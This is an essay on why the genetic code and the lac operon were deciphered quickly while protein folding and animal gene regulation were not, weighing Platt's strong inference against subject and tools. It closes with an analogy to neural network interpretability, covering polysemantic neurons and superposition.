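Biologists at first called the code universal. *The Evolution of Life Is a Road Paved with the DNA Quadruplet* reports that they have since found more than thirty different codes, and now call the original table the standard code. The exceptions occur in some bacteria and archaea, in the nuclei of some more complex organisms, and in mitochondria, the compartments that supply a cell with energy and have some DNA of their own. Human mitochondria, for example, read UGA as tryptophan instead of as a stop signal.

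Crick's argument that a change to the codon table would almost always kill the cell is weaker for mitochondria. Human mitochondrial DNA codes for only thirteen proteins, so a change to its table would affect far fewer proteins.

Even in *E. coli*, UGA does not always end a protein. In a few genes, a folded stretch of messenger RNA just after the codon makes the ribosome insert selenocysteine, a twenty-first amino acid, so the table alone is not enough to read those genes correctly. But such exceptions are rare, and the variant codes, which Nirenberg calls dialects of a single code, differ from the standard one in only a few entries.

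Biologists also still don't know why the code has these particular assignments. Xie (2021), in *Who is the missing “matchmaker” between proteins and nucleic acids?*, calls the code's origin one of the greatest mysteries and says most biologists are pessimistic about ever reconstructing it. Not knowing the origin didn't hold up the decipherment, because a biochemist could establish that UUU stands for phenylalanine without knowing why it does.

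### Finding the repressor and the operator

Jacob and Monod's 1961 paper contained two versions of the operon model, one in which the repressor binds to the operator in the DNA and one in which it binds to the messenger RNA. *The lac repressor* (Lewis, 2005) reports that they favoured the messenger RNA version. They also thought the repressor itself was probably RNA.

Their crosses could not distinguish between the two versions. If the cell copied the operator into the messenger, a damaged operator would still affect only the genes on that messenger, so it would act in cis, as a damaged stretch of DNA would.

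The idea that the repressor was RNA became less plausible in the mid-1960s, when geneticists found that some mutations in the i gene had created stop codons. A stop codon can disable a gene only if the gene's product is a protein.

The lac repressor was hard to isolate because, by Lewis's figure, it makes up less than 0.002% of the protein in a bacterium. It also isn't an enzyme, so biochemists could not find it by following a reaction. Mark Ptashne, who was looking for the repressor of the phage lambda, told Gitschier in *Irrepressible* that he was struck by how easily other people gave up. Gilbert and Müller-Hill tracked the lac repressor by its ability to bind a radioactive inducer, and they found mutant bacteria that made far more of the repressor than usual.

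They then spun radioactive repressor in a centrifuge with DNA. The repressor settled with DNA that contained the lac operator, but not with DNA from oᶜ mutants or when an inducer was present. The crosses could not show whether the repressor binds to DNA, but this experiment showed that it does, as in the version that Jacob and Monod had liked less.

To find the exact site, researchers let an enzyme digest the DNA while the repressor was attached. The repressor protected about 27 base pairs, which Gilbert and Allan Maxam sequenced in 1973. The sequence is nearly symmetrical about its central pair. Sadler and Betz later showed that a perfectly symmetrical version binds the repressor ten times more tightly than the natural operator does.

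Miller's group replaced the amino acids of the repressor one at a time, from position 2 to 329, and tested more than four thousand altered proteins. They could see which positions mattered, but often not why. For example, an iˢ repressor never responds to the inducer. It may be unable to bind the inducer, or it may bind it but not release the DNA. Cells with either defect look the same.

Biologists needed the protein's three-dimensional structure to tell such cases apart. Lewis recalled, as quoted in Bradford's *The lac Operon*, that when he told Gilbert he intended to solve it, Gilbert answered that "bigger men than you have tried". Lewis's team published the structure in 1996. They had crystallised the repressor in three forms (alone, with operator DNA, and with an inducer) so they could compare its shape when it binds the DNA with its shape when it releases it.

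### Activation, loops and the effect of glucose

The work on the repressor identified the molecules in a model whose logic was right, but other findings showed that the logic was incomplete.

The 1961 model did not explain why bacteria make very little β-galactosidase when both lactose and glucose are present, the effect behind Monod's growth curves.

Part of the explanation is an activator. When glucose runs short, the cell makes more of a small signalling molecule called cyclic AMP (cAMP), which binds to the cAMP receptor protein (CRP). The pair attaches to the DNA next to the promoter, where the enzyme RNA polymerase begins copying the genes into messenger RNA, and helps the polymerase bind. Without this help, the genes are only weakly on, even when the repressor is gone.

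Experiments by Hiroji Aiba's group in Japan in the 1990s count against Lewis's explanation of two-phase growth by the combination of repressor and activator. The group used bacteria with a mutant lac promoter that works without cAMP and CRP. If glucose acted mainly by lowering cAMP, these bacteria should have made β-galactosidase even with glucose present. But glucose still strongly inhibited production of the enzyme, and the bacteria still grew in two phases. The inhibition disappeared when the researchers added IPTG, an artificial inducer that can enter the cell without the permease.

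Glucose therefore acts largely by keeping lactose out of the cell. While the cell is taking up glucose, a protein from the glucose transport system blocks the lactose permease, so too little lactose gets in to remove the repressor. Biologists call this inducer exclusion. They did not have the main answer to Monod's 1940 question until more than fifty years after he asked it, about thirty years after his Nobel Prize.

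The operator was also more complicated than the model allowed. Bradford dates the discovery of two more operators, one on each side of the main one, to 1977. Researchers already had some genetic evidence that the second operator contributed weakly to repression. But according to *From adjacent activation in Escherichia coli and DNA cyclization to eukaryotic enhancers*, another group could not reproduce the data, so the data remained unpublished, and biologists ruled out a role for the extra operators.

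They changed their minds in the 1980s. The repressor has four identical subunits, and it can bind two operators at once, bending the DNA between them into a loop. If the repressor comes off the main operator, it stays nearby because it is still attached to the other one, and it soon binds again.

In 1990 Stefan Oehler and colleagues, in Müller-Hill's group, measured the effect by destroying operators in the bacterial chromosome. Destroying either extra operator made repression two to three times weaker, and destroying both made it more than fifty times weaker. On its own, the main operator reduced enzyme production only about twentyfold. Each extra operator can largely stand in for the other, so an experimenter who removed just one would have thought it unimportant.

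### Single cells that switch all or nothing

In 1957 Aaron Novick and Milton Weiner showed that, at low doses of an artificial inducer, each bacterium made β-galactosidase either at the full rate or hardly at all. A culture makes more of the enzyme when given more inducer, but this does not necessarily mean that every cell raises its production gradually.

Measurements on the whole culture cannot show whether every cell is partly on or only some cells are fully on. If 30% of the cells are fully on and the rest are off, the culture makes 30% of the maximum, just as it would if every cell were working at 30%.

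To distinguish the two cases, Novick and Weiner used a dose too low to switch new cells on but high enough to keep switched-on cells going. They diluted a partly induced culture so that each tube would usually receive at most one bacterium, then let the bacteria multiply at this dose. Each new culture was either fully induced or not induced, depending on whether its founding cell was induced. Gradual induction would have produced cultures at intermediate levels.

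The cause is positive feedback. The permease brings inducer into the cell, and the inducer turns on the genes, including the one for the permease. A cell that happens to make a few permease molecules takes in more inducer and makes more permease, while its neighbour stays off. Two genetically identical bacteria in the same medium can behave differently for generations because their histories differ.

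The 1961 model contains all the parts of this loop, but the diagram does not show whether the feedback is strong enough to give a cell two stable states, a property called bistability. That depends on how much permease the cell makes, how fast inducer leaks out and how sharply the repressor responds, so finding out requires numbers for all three.

### From the logic to the numbers

Esmaeili, Davison and colleagues (2015), in *PROKARYO*, built a simulation of the operon and surveyed earlier mathematical models. One of these has thirteen differential equations and another has five, and several ignore the effects of glucose. In the model they adopted, by Moisés Santillán and colleagues, the strength of repression is proportional to

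(K / (K + A))⁴.

Here A is the amount of allolactose, the natural inducer, and K is the amount at which half of the repressor's binding sites for it are occupied. The repressor has four subunits with one site each, and the expression is raised to the fourth power because it is the probability that all four sites are empty. When A equals K, only (1/2)⁴ = 1/16 of the repressors have all four sites empty. A moderate rise in allolactose can therefore release most of the repression.

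Esmaeili and colleagues point out that such equations are valid only for large numbers of molecules, and a single cell has few repressors and operators. When Milan van Hoek and Paulien Hogeweg let simulated lac operons evolve, the operons were bistable with artificial inducers but not with lactose. Bacteria digest lactose, which weakens the feedback, so the all-or-nothing switching that Novick and Weiner found may be less common in nature than in the laboratory.

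Physicists are still refining the theory. Yang, Rousseau and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Inducible Genetic Circuits*, study proteins that control genes and that switch between an active shape and an inactive one. For a protein with two sites for a small molecule, they write the probability of being active as

p(c) = (1 + c/K_A)² / [(1 + c/K_A)² + e^(−ε/kT) (1 + c/K_I)²].

In this formula, c is the concentration of the small molecule, and ε/kT is the energy difference between the shapes relative to the energy of thermal motion. K_A and K_I measure how tightly the molecule binds to the active and inactive shapes, and a smaller value means tighter binding. If the molecule binds the inactive shape more tightly, adding it makes the protein less active.

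The probability p has an upper and a lower limit. Suppose that e^(−ε/kT) is 0.01 and that the small molecule binds the inactive shape 100 times more tightly than the active shape. With none of the molecule present, p = 1/1.01, or about 0.99. With an unlimited amount, p = 1/(1 + 0.01 × 100²) = 1/101, or about 0.01. Adding the molecule can therefore reduce activity by at most a factor of about 100.

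Theorists usually look for bistability by varying how tightly a protein binds DNA, as though any value were possible. A cell usually adjusts the concentration of a small molecule instead, and the limits on p restrict the effective binding strength to a certain range. Yang and colleagues show that this range may miss the bistable region, so a circuit that can switch in theory might never switch in a cell. With their illustrative values, the range spans a factor of about a thousand. Lewis reports that IPTG similarly weakens the real lac repressor's binding to the operator by a factor of about a thousand.

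Their paper is theoretical, and its main analysis leaves out DNA loops. It covers simple circuits in general, such as a protein that activates its own gene, and doesn't fully explain the lac operon. Sixty-five years after the 1961 model, biologists can make many numerical predictions about the operon, but they still haven't agreed on when that work would be complete.

### The rest of the *E. coli* genome

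The operon model gave biologists the general idea of a protein that binds near a gene and controls it. Unlike the codon table, the model does not apply directly to every other gene in the bacterium. For each gene, biologists still have to find out which proteins bind, where they bind and what they respond to.

For most genes nobody has done this. Ireland, Beeler and colleagues (2020), in *Deciphering the regulatory genome of Escherichia coli*, estimated that the regulation of about 65% of the bacterium's promoters was unknown. They introduced a method called Reg-Seq to study about a hundred promoters at a time. They make many mutated copies of each promoter and give each copy a barcode, a short sequence that appears in the RNA made from it. By counting barcodes in the DNA and the RNA, they can tell how strongly each copy is expressed. They then calculate, for every position in the promoter,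 the mutual information

I = Σ p(m, μ) log₂ [p(m, μ) / (p(m) p(μ))],

where m records whether the base at that position is mutated and μ whether a barcode reading comes from DNA or RNA. If mutating the base has no effect on expression, m and μ are independent, the fraction equals 1 and the information is zero. A cluster of positions with high values suggests a binding site. The researchers then use a copy of that site as bait to pull the protein that binds it out of a cell extract.

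They included the lac promoter as a "gold standard" to check that the method recovered what earlier biologists had found. They examined 113 genes in all, under 12 growth conditions, and described the regulation of more than 80 promoters about which nothing had been known.

Five years later, Röschinger, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *The Environment-Dependent Regulatory Landscape of the E. coli Genome*, applied an improved version to 104 genes in 39 conditions. They estimated that the databases have no description of regulation for roughly 60% of E. coli genes, or some 2,700 out of about 4,500. Their standard is strict because a description must give the exact position of each binding site and identify the protein that binds there. The lac operon itself was not deciphered by this standard until the 1970s.

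About a third of the genes also have no established function. Röschinger and colleagues put the share at 35%, and *The microbial unknome, a repertoire for microbial chatting?* counts about 1,600 genes, or 34%, without experimental evidence of what they do.

Even when biologists know which protein controls a gene, they often don't know what signals the protein responds to. These signals are unknown for most such proteins in bacteria, according to *Predicting input signals of transcription factors in Escherichia coli* (Trouillon, Huber and colleagues, 2025). The study compared the estimated activity of 173 of these proteins with the levels of 279 small molecules across 40 conditions, and predicted new signals for 41 of the proteins.

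Another approach looks for groups of genes whose activity rises and falls together, without considering individual binding sites. *Disentangling factors affecting bacterial transcriptional regulatory network inference* reports that, across 1,035 measurements of *E. coli* gene expression, such groups explained the activity of 1,915 genes well and 2,342 others less well. A gene's activity can be poorly explained because it hardly changed in the conditions tested, so a poor result does not prove that the gene's regulation is complicated.

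### What contemporaries expected

People at the time first overestimated and then underestimated how long the code would take to decipher. Those who thought in terms of genetic methods, comparing mutations with the altered proteins they cause, expected the table to take 20 to 30 years. Forecasts became much shorter after the poly-U experiment. Crick hoped for a full solution in 1961, and according to the National Library of Medicine, the New York Times predicted that year that the code "will be cracked before the year is out". In 1966 Zubay called the pace miraculous, but he also noted that the work had taken a few years longer than Crick predicted.

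Both mistakes came from assumptions about method. The long forecast was made without anticipating a cell extract that would translate artificial RNA. The short one was based on the first codon, as if the rest would follow at a similar pace, but RNA made of a single base could not reveal codons with mixed bases.

Nirenberg made a more accurate forecast about a smaller task. In 1959 he estimated he would need two years to set up a cell-free system and find out whether RNA or DNA stimulates protein synthesis, and he was about right. Zamecnik's group had already made such extracts, so he could see most of the steps in advance. In 1961 nobody could have listed the steps to the full codon table, because the triplet-binding test and Khorana's repeating messages had not been invented yet.

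## Why these problems were solved quickly: method, subject or tools

The genetic code and the lac operon may have been deciphered quickly because the researchers reasoned unusually well, because the problems were unusually easy, or because the researchers had the right tools and some luck. Which explanation is right matters for the analogy with neural networks, because people in another field can copy a way of reasoning but not the properties of a problem.

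### Platt's case for strong inference

John Platt, a biophysicist at the University of Chicago, thought the main cause was method. Platt (1964), in *Strong Inference*, argued that some sciences move perhaps ten times faster than others because the people in them reason more systematically. They repeat these steps:

1. Think of several hypotheses that could explain the facts.
2. Design an experiment whose possible results would each exclude at least one hypothesis, as nearly as possible.
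3. Carry it out so as to get a clean result.
4. Divide what survives into more detailed hypotheses and start again.

The method goes back to Francis Bacon, and Platt did not claim it was new. He thought it was unusual to apply it every time, explicitly and in writing. He also borrowed the geologist T. C. Chamberlin's 1897 advice to consider several hypotheses, because a scientist with only one becomes attached to it like a parent and finds it harder to give up.

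The procedure could be fast because an ideal yes-or-no experiment excludes half of the remaining hypotheses, so six experiments are enough to reduce 64 hypotheses to one. If each experiment excluded only one hypothesis, it would take 63.

Platt recounts what Leo Szilard said at a 1958 biophysics conference in Boulder, Colorado. Szilard, who had helped Monod to accept the repressor, told the audience that biologists were closer than they believed to understanding how cells induce enzymes, make proteins and form antibodies. He said it could take fifty years with stupid experiments, but anyone who thought about how cells could possibly make proteins would find "only about 5 different ways, not 50", and a few experiments would distinguish them.

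Szilard was right about enzymes and proteins. Jacob and Monod had their model three years later, and the codon table was complete after eight years. Antibodies took longer to explain, although the people studying them reasoned the same way. Platt praised Joshua Lederberg for a 1959 paper that set out nine propositions about antibody formation for others to refute. Nobumichi Hozumi and Susumu Tonegawa showed only in 1976 that the body produces such a variety of antibodies by cutting and rejoining DNA.

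Platt cited a series of molecular biology experiments as evidence that the method worked. Watson and Crick's model raised the question of whether the two strands of DNA stay together or separate when a cell divides, and Matthew Meselson and Franklin Stahl showed that they separate. Benzer showed that his genetic map of a phage had to be a line, without loops or branches.

Platt admitted that any field could supply a few experiments like these, so he relied more on the researchers' habits. He wrote that Crick and Brenner's blackboards in Cambridge usually had the latest result at the top, two or three possible explanations under it, and then experiments to choose between them. He also admired the "logical density" of Jacob and Monod's papers.

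Platt called the usual explanations for fast progress, such as an easier subject, better people or more money, "important but inadequate", but he gave no argument for this. He did accept that the subject forces biologists to plan, because it contains so much detail that they could otherwise waste decades on uninformative experiments. This may explain why molecular biologists adopted the method, but it doesn't explain why the method worked on their problems.

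### A problem that comes apart

The codon table is the clearest example of a problem that was solved quickly because of its subject. There are far too many possible tables (about 4 × 10⁸⁴) to eliminate one at a time, but the entries are nearly independent. A biochemist can establish that UUU stands for phenylalanine without knowing what GCA stands for, and the result remains true when the rest of the table is filled in. Nirenberg's group therefore needed only 1,280 binding tests, most of which were routine once the test existed.

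The units were also discrete. Nothing lies between U and C, or between lysine and proline, so a measurement only had to be accurate enough to identify one item from a short list. Once the binding test had matched AAA to lysine, a more accurate measurement would not have changed that entry in the codon table.

The code can also be separated from most of what a cell does. An extract of broken cells reads UUU correctly although it can no longer grow, divide or respond to food. Researchers in Cambridge tested this separation in living cells with a strain of *E. coli* called Syn57, which they reported in 2025 and Wilkins describes in *Why is the genetic code the way it is?*. They replaced seven of the 64 codons throughout the genome with other codons of the same meaning. The bacteria survived these changes, more than 100,000 in all, but need about four hours to divide, where normal *E. coli* needs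 one. The choice between codons of the same meaning therefore seems to matter to the cell, perhaps because it affects how fast the cell makes proteins, but biochemists could ignore this when working out the table.

Because nearly all organisms share one genetic code, researchers could combine results from tobacco mosaic virus, human haemoglobin, phage T4 and *E. coli* to decipher it. If every species had its own code, Nirenberg could have learned nothing about his bacterial extract from results on the virus.

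The lac operon has no table like the genetic code's and had to be studied in living cells, but it has few parts, and each can be disabled by a single mutation. Experiments also usually gave clear results, such as whether a cell made the enzyme without an inducer, much as the work on the code tested whether a phage with a damaged rII gene grew on strain K. Working out the operon's logic took longer than working out the code, as one would expect if these properties matter, since the operon has fewer of them.

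### Extracts, artificial RNA and a forgiving gene

On the third explanation, these problems could be solved only once the right tools existed. Microbiologists had known about enzyme adaptation since about 1900, but the repressor hypothesis came only after geneticists had learned to mate bacteria. Similarly, other researchers had developed cell extracts and artificial RNA for their own purposes, and Nirenberg and Matthaei deciphered the first codon soon after combining the two.

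The table took about five years with these tools, while the old forecast for genetic methods was 20 to 30 years. This suggests that the tools sped up the work by roughly a factor of four to six, although one side of the comparison is only a forecast.

Tools were not enough. Two other laboratories had similar tools but chose poly-A and missed its product. Nirenberg and Matthaei were also lucky with their magnesium concentration. Crick's group was lucky too, because the phage gene they used for the frameshift experiment has a stretch it can largely function without.

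Money probably helped too. The sixteen pairs of bases that NIH ordered for Leder cost $24,000. In Science 2.0's *Soft vs hard science part II*, the philosopher and biologist Massimo Pigliucci criticises Platt for dismissing money so quickly, and adds that well-funded and fashionable fields attract more talented students. But he points out that governments have spent huge sums on cancer without coming close to eliminating it.

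### Objections to Platt's account

O'Donohue and Buchanan (2001) make eight criticisms of Platt in *The Weakness of Strong Inference*. The most damaging is that he never showed that successful sciences use strong inference more often than unsuccessful ones. They also argue that more careful histories of his examples don't support the claim that the researchers used strong inference.

The history of the lac operon supports this. Monod and Cohn had discussed the right answer, but Monod spent years on generalized induction, the kind of single ruling theory that Chamberlin had warned about. Platt remarked that scientists often write papers as though they'd had his steps in mind all along, yet he took the style of Jacob and Monod's papers as evidence of how the two men worked.

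Much of the work on the codon table was not strong inference either. Matthaei used his twenty mixtures to find out which amino acid poly-U coded for, not to test rival theories of protein synthesis, and he would have learned something useful whichever it was.

Another of the eight criticisms is that nobody can list every possible hypothesis. All the coding schemes that theorists had proposed by 1958 were wrong, so an experimenter who excluded all but one would have been left with a false theory. O'Donohue and Buchanan also say that Platt neglected the knowledge a scientist needs to pose the problem. In 1940 Monod could not have hypothesized that a molecule blocks a gene's DNA, because nobody had yet shown that genes consist of DNA.

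They add that no experiment can exclude a hypothesis with certainty, because every prediction also depends on other assumptions, and one of those may be wrong when the prediction fails. For example, the frameshift experiment depended on an assumption about how acridines damage DNA, so Crick's group needed many crosses whose results could be checked against one another. Pigliucci (2002), in *Are ecology and evolutionary biology “soft” sciences?*, agrees that this is a problem for Platt but thinks it is less serious in molecular biology than in psychology or ecology, where researchers have more reason to doubt the assumptions behind a test.

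Some evidence suggests that strong tests can even mislead. McDonald (1992), in *Is strong inference really superior to simple inference?*, reviews an experiment in which people who ran such tests were much less likely to find the truth than people who ran simple tests of a false hypothesis. One experiment on volunteers is weak evidence about professional biologists, but it does count against Platt's claim that no method is faster.

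In an essay on Science 2.0, Pigliucci explains that strong inference suits questions with a few mutually exclusive answers, like those in Platt's examples. DNA has either two strands or three, and subatomic particles either always obey a certain mirror symmetry or they don't. Yet no one crucial experiment settled even the number of strands, since Watson and Crick had to combine several kinds of evidence.

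He also notes that by the 1990s molecular biology's machines were producing masses of data about whole genomes, which researchers had to analyse statistically, and that progress towards understanding organisms became much slower than people had promised. Progress probably slowed because molecular biologists had moved on to questions with too many interacting causes, not because they had forgotten how to exclude hypotheses.

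Platt's defenders have mostly valued the article as advice. *Philosophy of science*, a collection of reading notes, quotes a 2006 paper by R. H. Davis, who thought both critics and admirers had taken "an inspirational tract" far too seriously. In 2014 the biologist Douglas Fudge praised Platt's article in *Fifty years of J. R. Platt's strong inference* for showing students that good reasoning is a skill they can learn, and he gives it to every new member of his laboratory. He doesn't respond to the historical criticisms, and he grants that nobody needed strong inference to sequence the human genome, although he expects it to help explain the patterns in such data. Strong inference could make individual scientists better without being the reason one field advanced faster than another.

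### How a protein's sequence determines its shape

One way to test Platt's explanation is to keep the method roughly the same and change the subject. Protein folding is a good comparison because many of the same people and institutions worked on it. In 1957 Crick supposed that the order of amino acids alone determines a protein's shape, but he left open how it does so.

Christian Anfinsen soon found strong evidence that Crick was right. Around 1961, at NIH, where Nirenberg also worked, Anfinsen and his colleagues used chemicals to unfold the enzyme ribonuclease. When they removed the chemicals and let the enzyme's internal bonds form again, it recovered its shape and activity. At about the same time, John Kendrew and Max Perutz worked out the first protein structures, those of myoglobin and haemoglobin, in the same Cambridge unit as Crick and Brenner.

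The folding problem therefore had a precise statement and a known set of twenty units, and people worked on it down the corridor from the blackboards that Platt admired. But nobody could reliably predict a protein's shape from its sequence for about sixty years.

Cyrus Levinthal explained part of the difficulty in 1969. He had been on Szilard's side at Boulder, where he advised biologists to study the simplest system that has the properties they are interested in. A chain can bend at each amino acid. If each of 100 amino acids can take just three positions, the chain has

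3¹⁰⁰ ≈ 5 × 10⁴⁷

possible shapes. At ten trillion shapes a second, trying them all would take more than 10²⁷ years. Real proteins usually fold in seconds or less, so they cannot be searching at random.

This number is enormous, but it is far smaller than the number of possible codon tables. Folding is harder because it cannot be solved one amino acid at a time. Amino acids that are far apart in the chain may touch in the folded protein, so the right position for one depends on the positions of many others. The answer is also different for every protein, and it consists of the coordinates of thousands of atoms instead of a label from a short list.

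Every two years since 1994, researchers have tested their programs for predicting protein structure in an international contest, using proteins whose structures are not yet public. Quanta Magazine's *How AI Revolutionized Protein Science, but Didn’t End It* (2024) describes the December 2020 meeting at which AlphaFold, a neural network from Google DeepMind, changed the field. AlphaFold was trained on about 170,000 structures that biologists had determined by experiment over half a century. It also compared related proteins from different species. When two amino acids touch, a mutation in one is often accompanied by a mutation in the other, so these comparisons give clues about which parts of the chain are close together.

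This result came from a large store of examples and a way of learning from them, rather than from listing possible mechanisms and excluding all but one.

The contest has since moved on to harder tasks. *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一* (Mao and Yang, 2026) reports on the seventeenth round, held in Rome, where entrants also had to predict how several proteins fit together, how antibodies bind their targets, and how accurate a predicted structure is. A Chinese team came first in several categories by running several prediction programs and selecting the best of the structures they produced. Biologists also have far more predicted structures to work with. *New protein-folding AI vastly expands on Alphafold's efforts* (Callaway and Naddaf, 2026) describes an open atlas, made with a program called ESMFold2, that greatly enlarges the number of known proteins.

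General-purpose AI agents can now predict protein structures too, but they seem to depend heavily on stored examples. Zheng (2026), in *Dream-Folding-Bench*, found that the agents do reasonably well when they can use databases of sequences and structures, and much worse when they can't. Ouyang tested one of Anthropic's models and reached the conclusion in the paper's title, *Frontier models fold proteins with recall, not reasoning*.

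Biologists can predict the shapes of most single proteins, and successful prediction was the standard they applied to the codon table. But nobody has a set of rules for folding as short as the codon table, which a student can use by hand. Predicting the final shape also doesn't explain how the chain folds into it.

### How animals regulate their genes

The second slow problem grew out of work on the lac operon. Nearly all the cells in an animal have the same DNA, but a liver cell and a nerve cell use different genes. In 1961 Monod and Jacob suggested that circuits of repressors and operators, like those in bacteria, might explain these differences.

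Several of the people Platt admired later worked on animals. Brenner took up a small worm in the 1960s, and Jacob turned to mouse embryos around 1970. In 1971 Crick published a general model of animal chromosomes, which placed the sites that control genes in unpaired stretches of DNA, but the model was wrong. If method had been the main reason for the earlier successes, these people should have been able to repeat them.

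Animals lack several of the features that made the operon manageable. The lac operator is next to the genes it controls. In 1981 researchers found the first enhancer, a stretch of viral DNA that increased a gene's activity from thousands of bases away and worked in either direction. An enhancer's position therefore does not reveal which gene it controls. Animal DNA is also wrapped around proteins that affect which parts of it are accessible, and the accessible parts differ between cell types. Breeding experiments are also slower, because a new generation takes about ten weeks in mice and an hour or less in *E. coli*.

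Gene cloning and sequencing made the problem approachable from the 1970s on. More recently, biologists have learned to measure gene activity in millions of single cells and to train neural networks on the results. *AlphaGenome 2 predicts regulatory activity and variant effects across cell states*, by Gayoso, Mottram and colleagues, presents a network that Google DeepMind released in November 2026. The network takes a million bases of human or mouse DNA and a type of cell, and predicts how active the genes are and how a change in the sequence would affect them. Part of its training used cells drawn from 107 million human activity profiles.

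In one test, the researchers looked for DNA differences that change gene activity in particular cells. With the threshold set so that 90% of its picks were correct, AlphaGenome 2 found twice as many of these differences as earlier models. But the same paper says that biologists have catalogued cells faster than they have learned how such differences affect them. Experiments can't easily close this gap, because biologists can either test thousands of sequences at once outside their normal place in the chromosome, where they may behave differently, or edit them in place, which so far works only for a limited number of sites and cell types.

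Another DeepMind project shows the size of the task. *AlphaGenome Atlas* (Kohli and Avsec, 2026) introduced a database that predicts the effect of every possible single-letter change in the human genome. There are 9 billion such changes, three for each of about three billion positions, according to *Google's map of every possible DNA typo could speed up rare disease* (Constantin, 2026), and the effect of a change can differ among hundreds of cell types. The codon table has 64 entries, all established by experiment, while the atlas consists of predictions.

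### How far the comparison goes

The table puts the four problems side by side. For the lac operon it counts only the logic of the system.

| | Genetic code | Lac operon | Protein shape | Animal gene regulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1953 | 1940 | 1957 | 1961 |
| Main result | 1966 | 1961 | 2020 | still incomplete |
| Years | 13 | 21 | 63 | 65 so far |
| Size of the answer | 64 entries | a few genes and a switch | thousands of coordinates per protein | billions of possible changes, hundreds of cell types |
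| Parts can be tested separately | yes | mostly | no | sometimes |
| Typical test result | binds or does not | enzyme or almost none | a measured structure | a change in amount |

The comparison is fairly good evidence that strong inference was not sufficient. Crick, Brenner and Jacob did not work out how animal genes are regulated in ten years, and the people who worked near them could not predict how proteins fold.

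It cannot show that the method was unnecessary, because nobody tried to decipher the code without it under otherwise similar conditions. The theorists of the 1950s come closest, since they produced many hypotheses but could test few of them, and they achieved little apart from Brenner's proof and the adaptor. But they also lacked the necessary tools, so we can't attribute their failure to method alone. Nor has anyone measured how often researchers on each problem reasoned in Platt's way. The claim that the method stayed roughly constant is an inference from the people and laboratories involved, and it is open to the objection O'Donohue and Buchanan raised against Platt.

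Subject and tools are harder to separate, because the subject partly determines which tools are possible. Poly-U was useful because a chain of one base contains the same codon wherever reading starts. Protein folding has no equivalent, since a chain of one amino acid reveals little about how a mixed chain folds. By 2000 biologists had thousands of protein structures and much better computers than in 1961, but they still could not reliably predict most proteins' shapes. This suggests that the subject mattered more than the tools.

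However, researchers began to make progress on both slow problems when new tools arrived, even though proteins and animal cells had not become any simpler. Most plausibly, the subject determined how powerful the tools had to be, and the code and the operon needed only tools available by about 1960. Four cases are too few to establish this, especially since their outcomes are already known.

### The properties that best explain the speed

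Given these limits, the following properties are the most likely reasons the two problems were solved quickly. The operon problem lacked the fourth and fifth and had the third only in part.

1. The units were discrete and few, and biologists knew most of them from chemistry or could identify them by mutation.
2. The question was precise enough for researchers to list possible answers, and some experiments could exclude a whole class of them.
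3. Researchers could establish one part of the answer without knowing the rest, and it stayed true as they added more.
4. The answer was finite and small, so everyone could tell how much was missing.
5. The same answer held for nearly all organisms, so different laboratories could combine results from different materials.
6. The mechanism still worked after researchers had removed it from its surroundings or put it in a simpler setting, such as an extract or a partial diploid.
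7. Researchers could choose the input or break one part at a time, using artificial RNA or mutants.
8. Tests were quick and cheap, and their results were usually clear without precise measurement.

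## Whether networks have discrete units like bases, codons and genes

Biologists could study the code and the operon piece by piece because the pieces were few and clearly separate. The analogy requires neural networks to have pieces like that too. But "discrete" can mean several things, and a system may be discrete in only some of those senses.

### Four tests of discreteness

1. Separate states: each unit is in one of a few distinct states, with nothing in between.
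2. Known inventory: the list of units is finite, and researchers agree on it.
3. Same meaning in every context: a unit does the same job wherever it occurs.
4. Combination without interference: putting units together does not change what each one contributes.

| Test | Genetic code | Lac operon |
|---|---|---|
| Separate states | yes, a base is U or C and never something between | mostly, a gene works or is broken, but a culture can make any amount of enzyme |
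| Known inventory | yes, 4 bases and 64 codons | only in hindsight, since mutants revealed the parts one by one |
| Same meaning in every context | nearly, with exceptions such as UGA | mostly, though an operator controls only the genes beside it |
| Combination without interference | yes, once the reading frame is fixed | for most parts, but not for the three operators |

The lac operators are an example of interference, since removing both extra operators weakens repression far more than expected from the effects of removing each one alone. Jacob and Monod worked out the operon's logic without knowing that the extra operators existed, so a system can fall short on these tests and still be understandable in outline.

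A language model reads and writes discrete tokens from a fixed list, but the activations it computes in between vary almost continuously. The question is whether those activations contain units that pass the tests.

### Neurons with several meanings

Neurons are the obvious candidates for discrete units. Their number is known, but many of them do not have a single meaning.

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, studied individual neurons in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, and could interpret many of them. One family of neurons detects curves, each at a different orientation, and the researchers understood it well enough to set the weights by hand and get similar behaviour. But another neuron, 4e:55, responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Images that the researchers generated to excite it strongly contained whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts,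 so the neuron was not detecting some subtle property that cats and cars share.

Such neurons, which researchers call polysemantic, also make the connections between neurons hard to interpret. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another neuron with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible relationships, which nobody can examine separately. According to Sharkey and colleagues, attention heads have the same problem, and some representations may be spread over several layers.

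Olah and his colleagues therefore proposed that the fundamental units are features. They called this claim speculative and compared it with three claims Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839. Biologists still accept two of Schwann's claims, but the third was badly wrong.

Olah (2022), in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, explains why researchers need to find the right units. A weight describes how one activation affects another, so a researcher can't interpret it without knowing what the two activations represent. Someone who reverse-engineers an unfamiliar computer program has to divide its memory into variables for the same reason.

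But Olah found it surprisingly hard to define a feature. Defining it as a property that people can put into words excludes anything a network represents that people don't understand. If it is any function of the input, then "car or cat" is as good a feature as "car". Olah preferred to define features as whatever independent units a network's representation divides into, which leaves open whether there are any. Biochemists could identify the base adenine by its chemistry long before anyone knew what it coded for, but nobody has a way to identify features independently of interpreting them.

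### Superposition

Superposition would explain why neurons have several meanings. The simplest case has three features and only two neurons. Give each feature a direction of length 1 in the plane, with 120 degrees between neighbours:

v₁ = (1, 0), v₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), v₃ = (−0.5, −0.87).

The dot product measures how much two directions overlap. It is the product of their first coordinates plus the product of their second coordinates, and it is 0 when the directions are perpendicular. Three directions in a plane cannot all be perpendicular to each other, and here every pair has a dot product of −0.5.

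The network represents a feature by adding its direction to the activations. A later neuron can read the feature by taking the dot product of the activations with the same direction and setting negative results to zero.

| Active features | Activations | Dot products with v₁, v₂, v₃ | Readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
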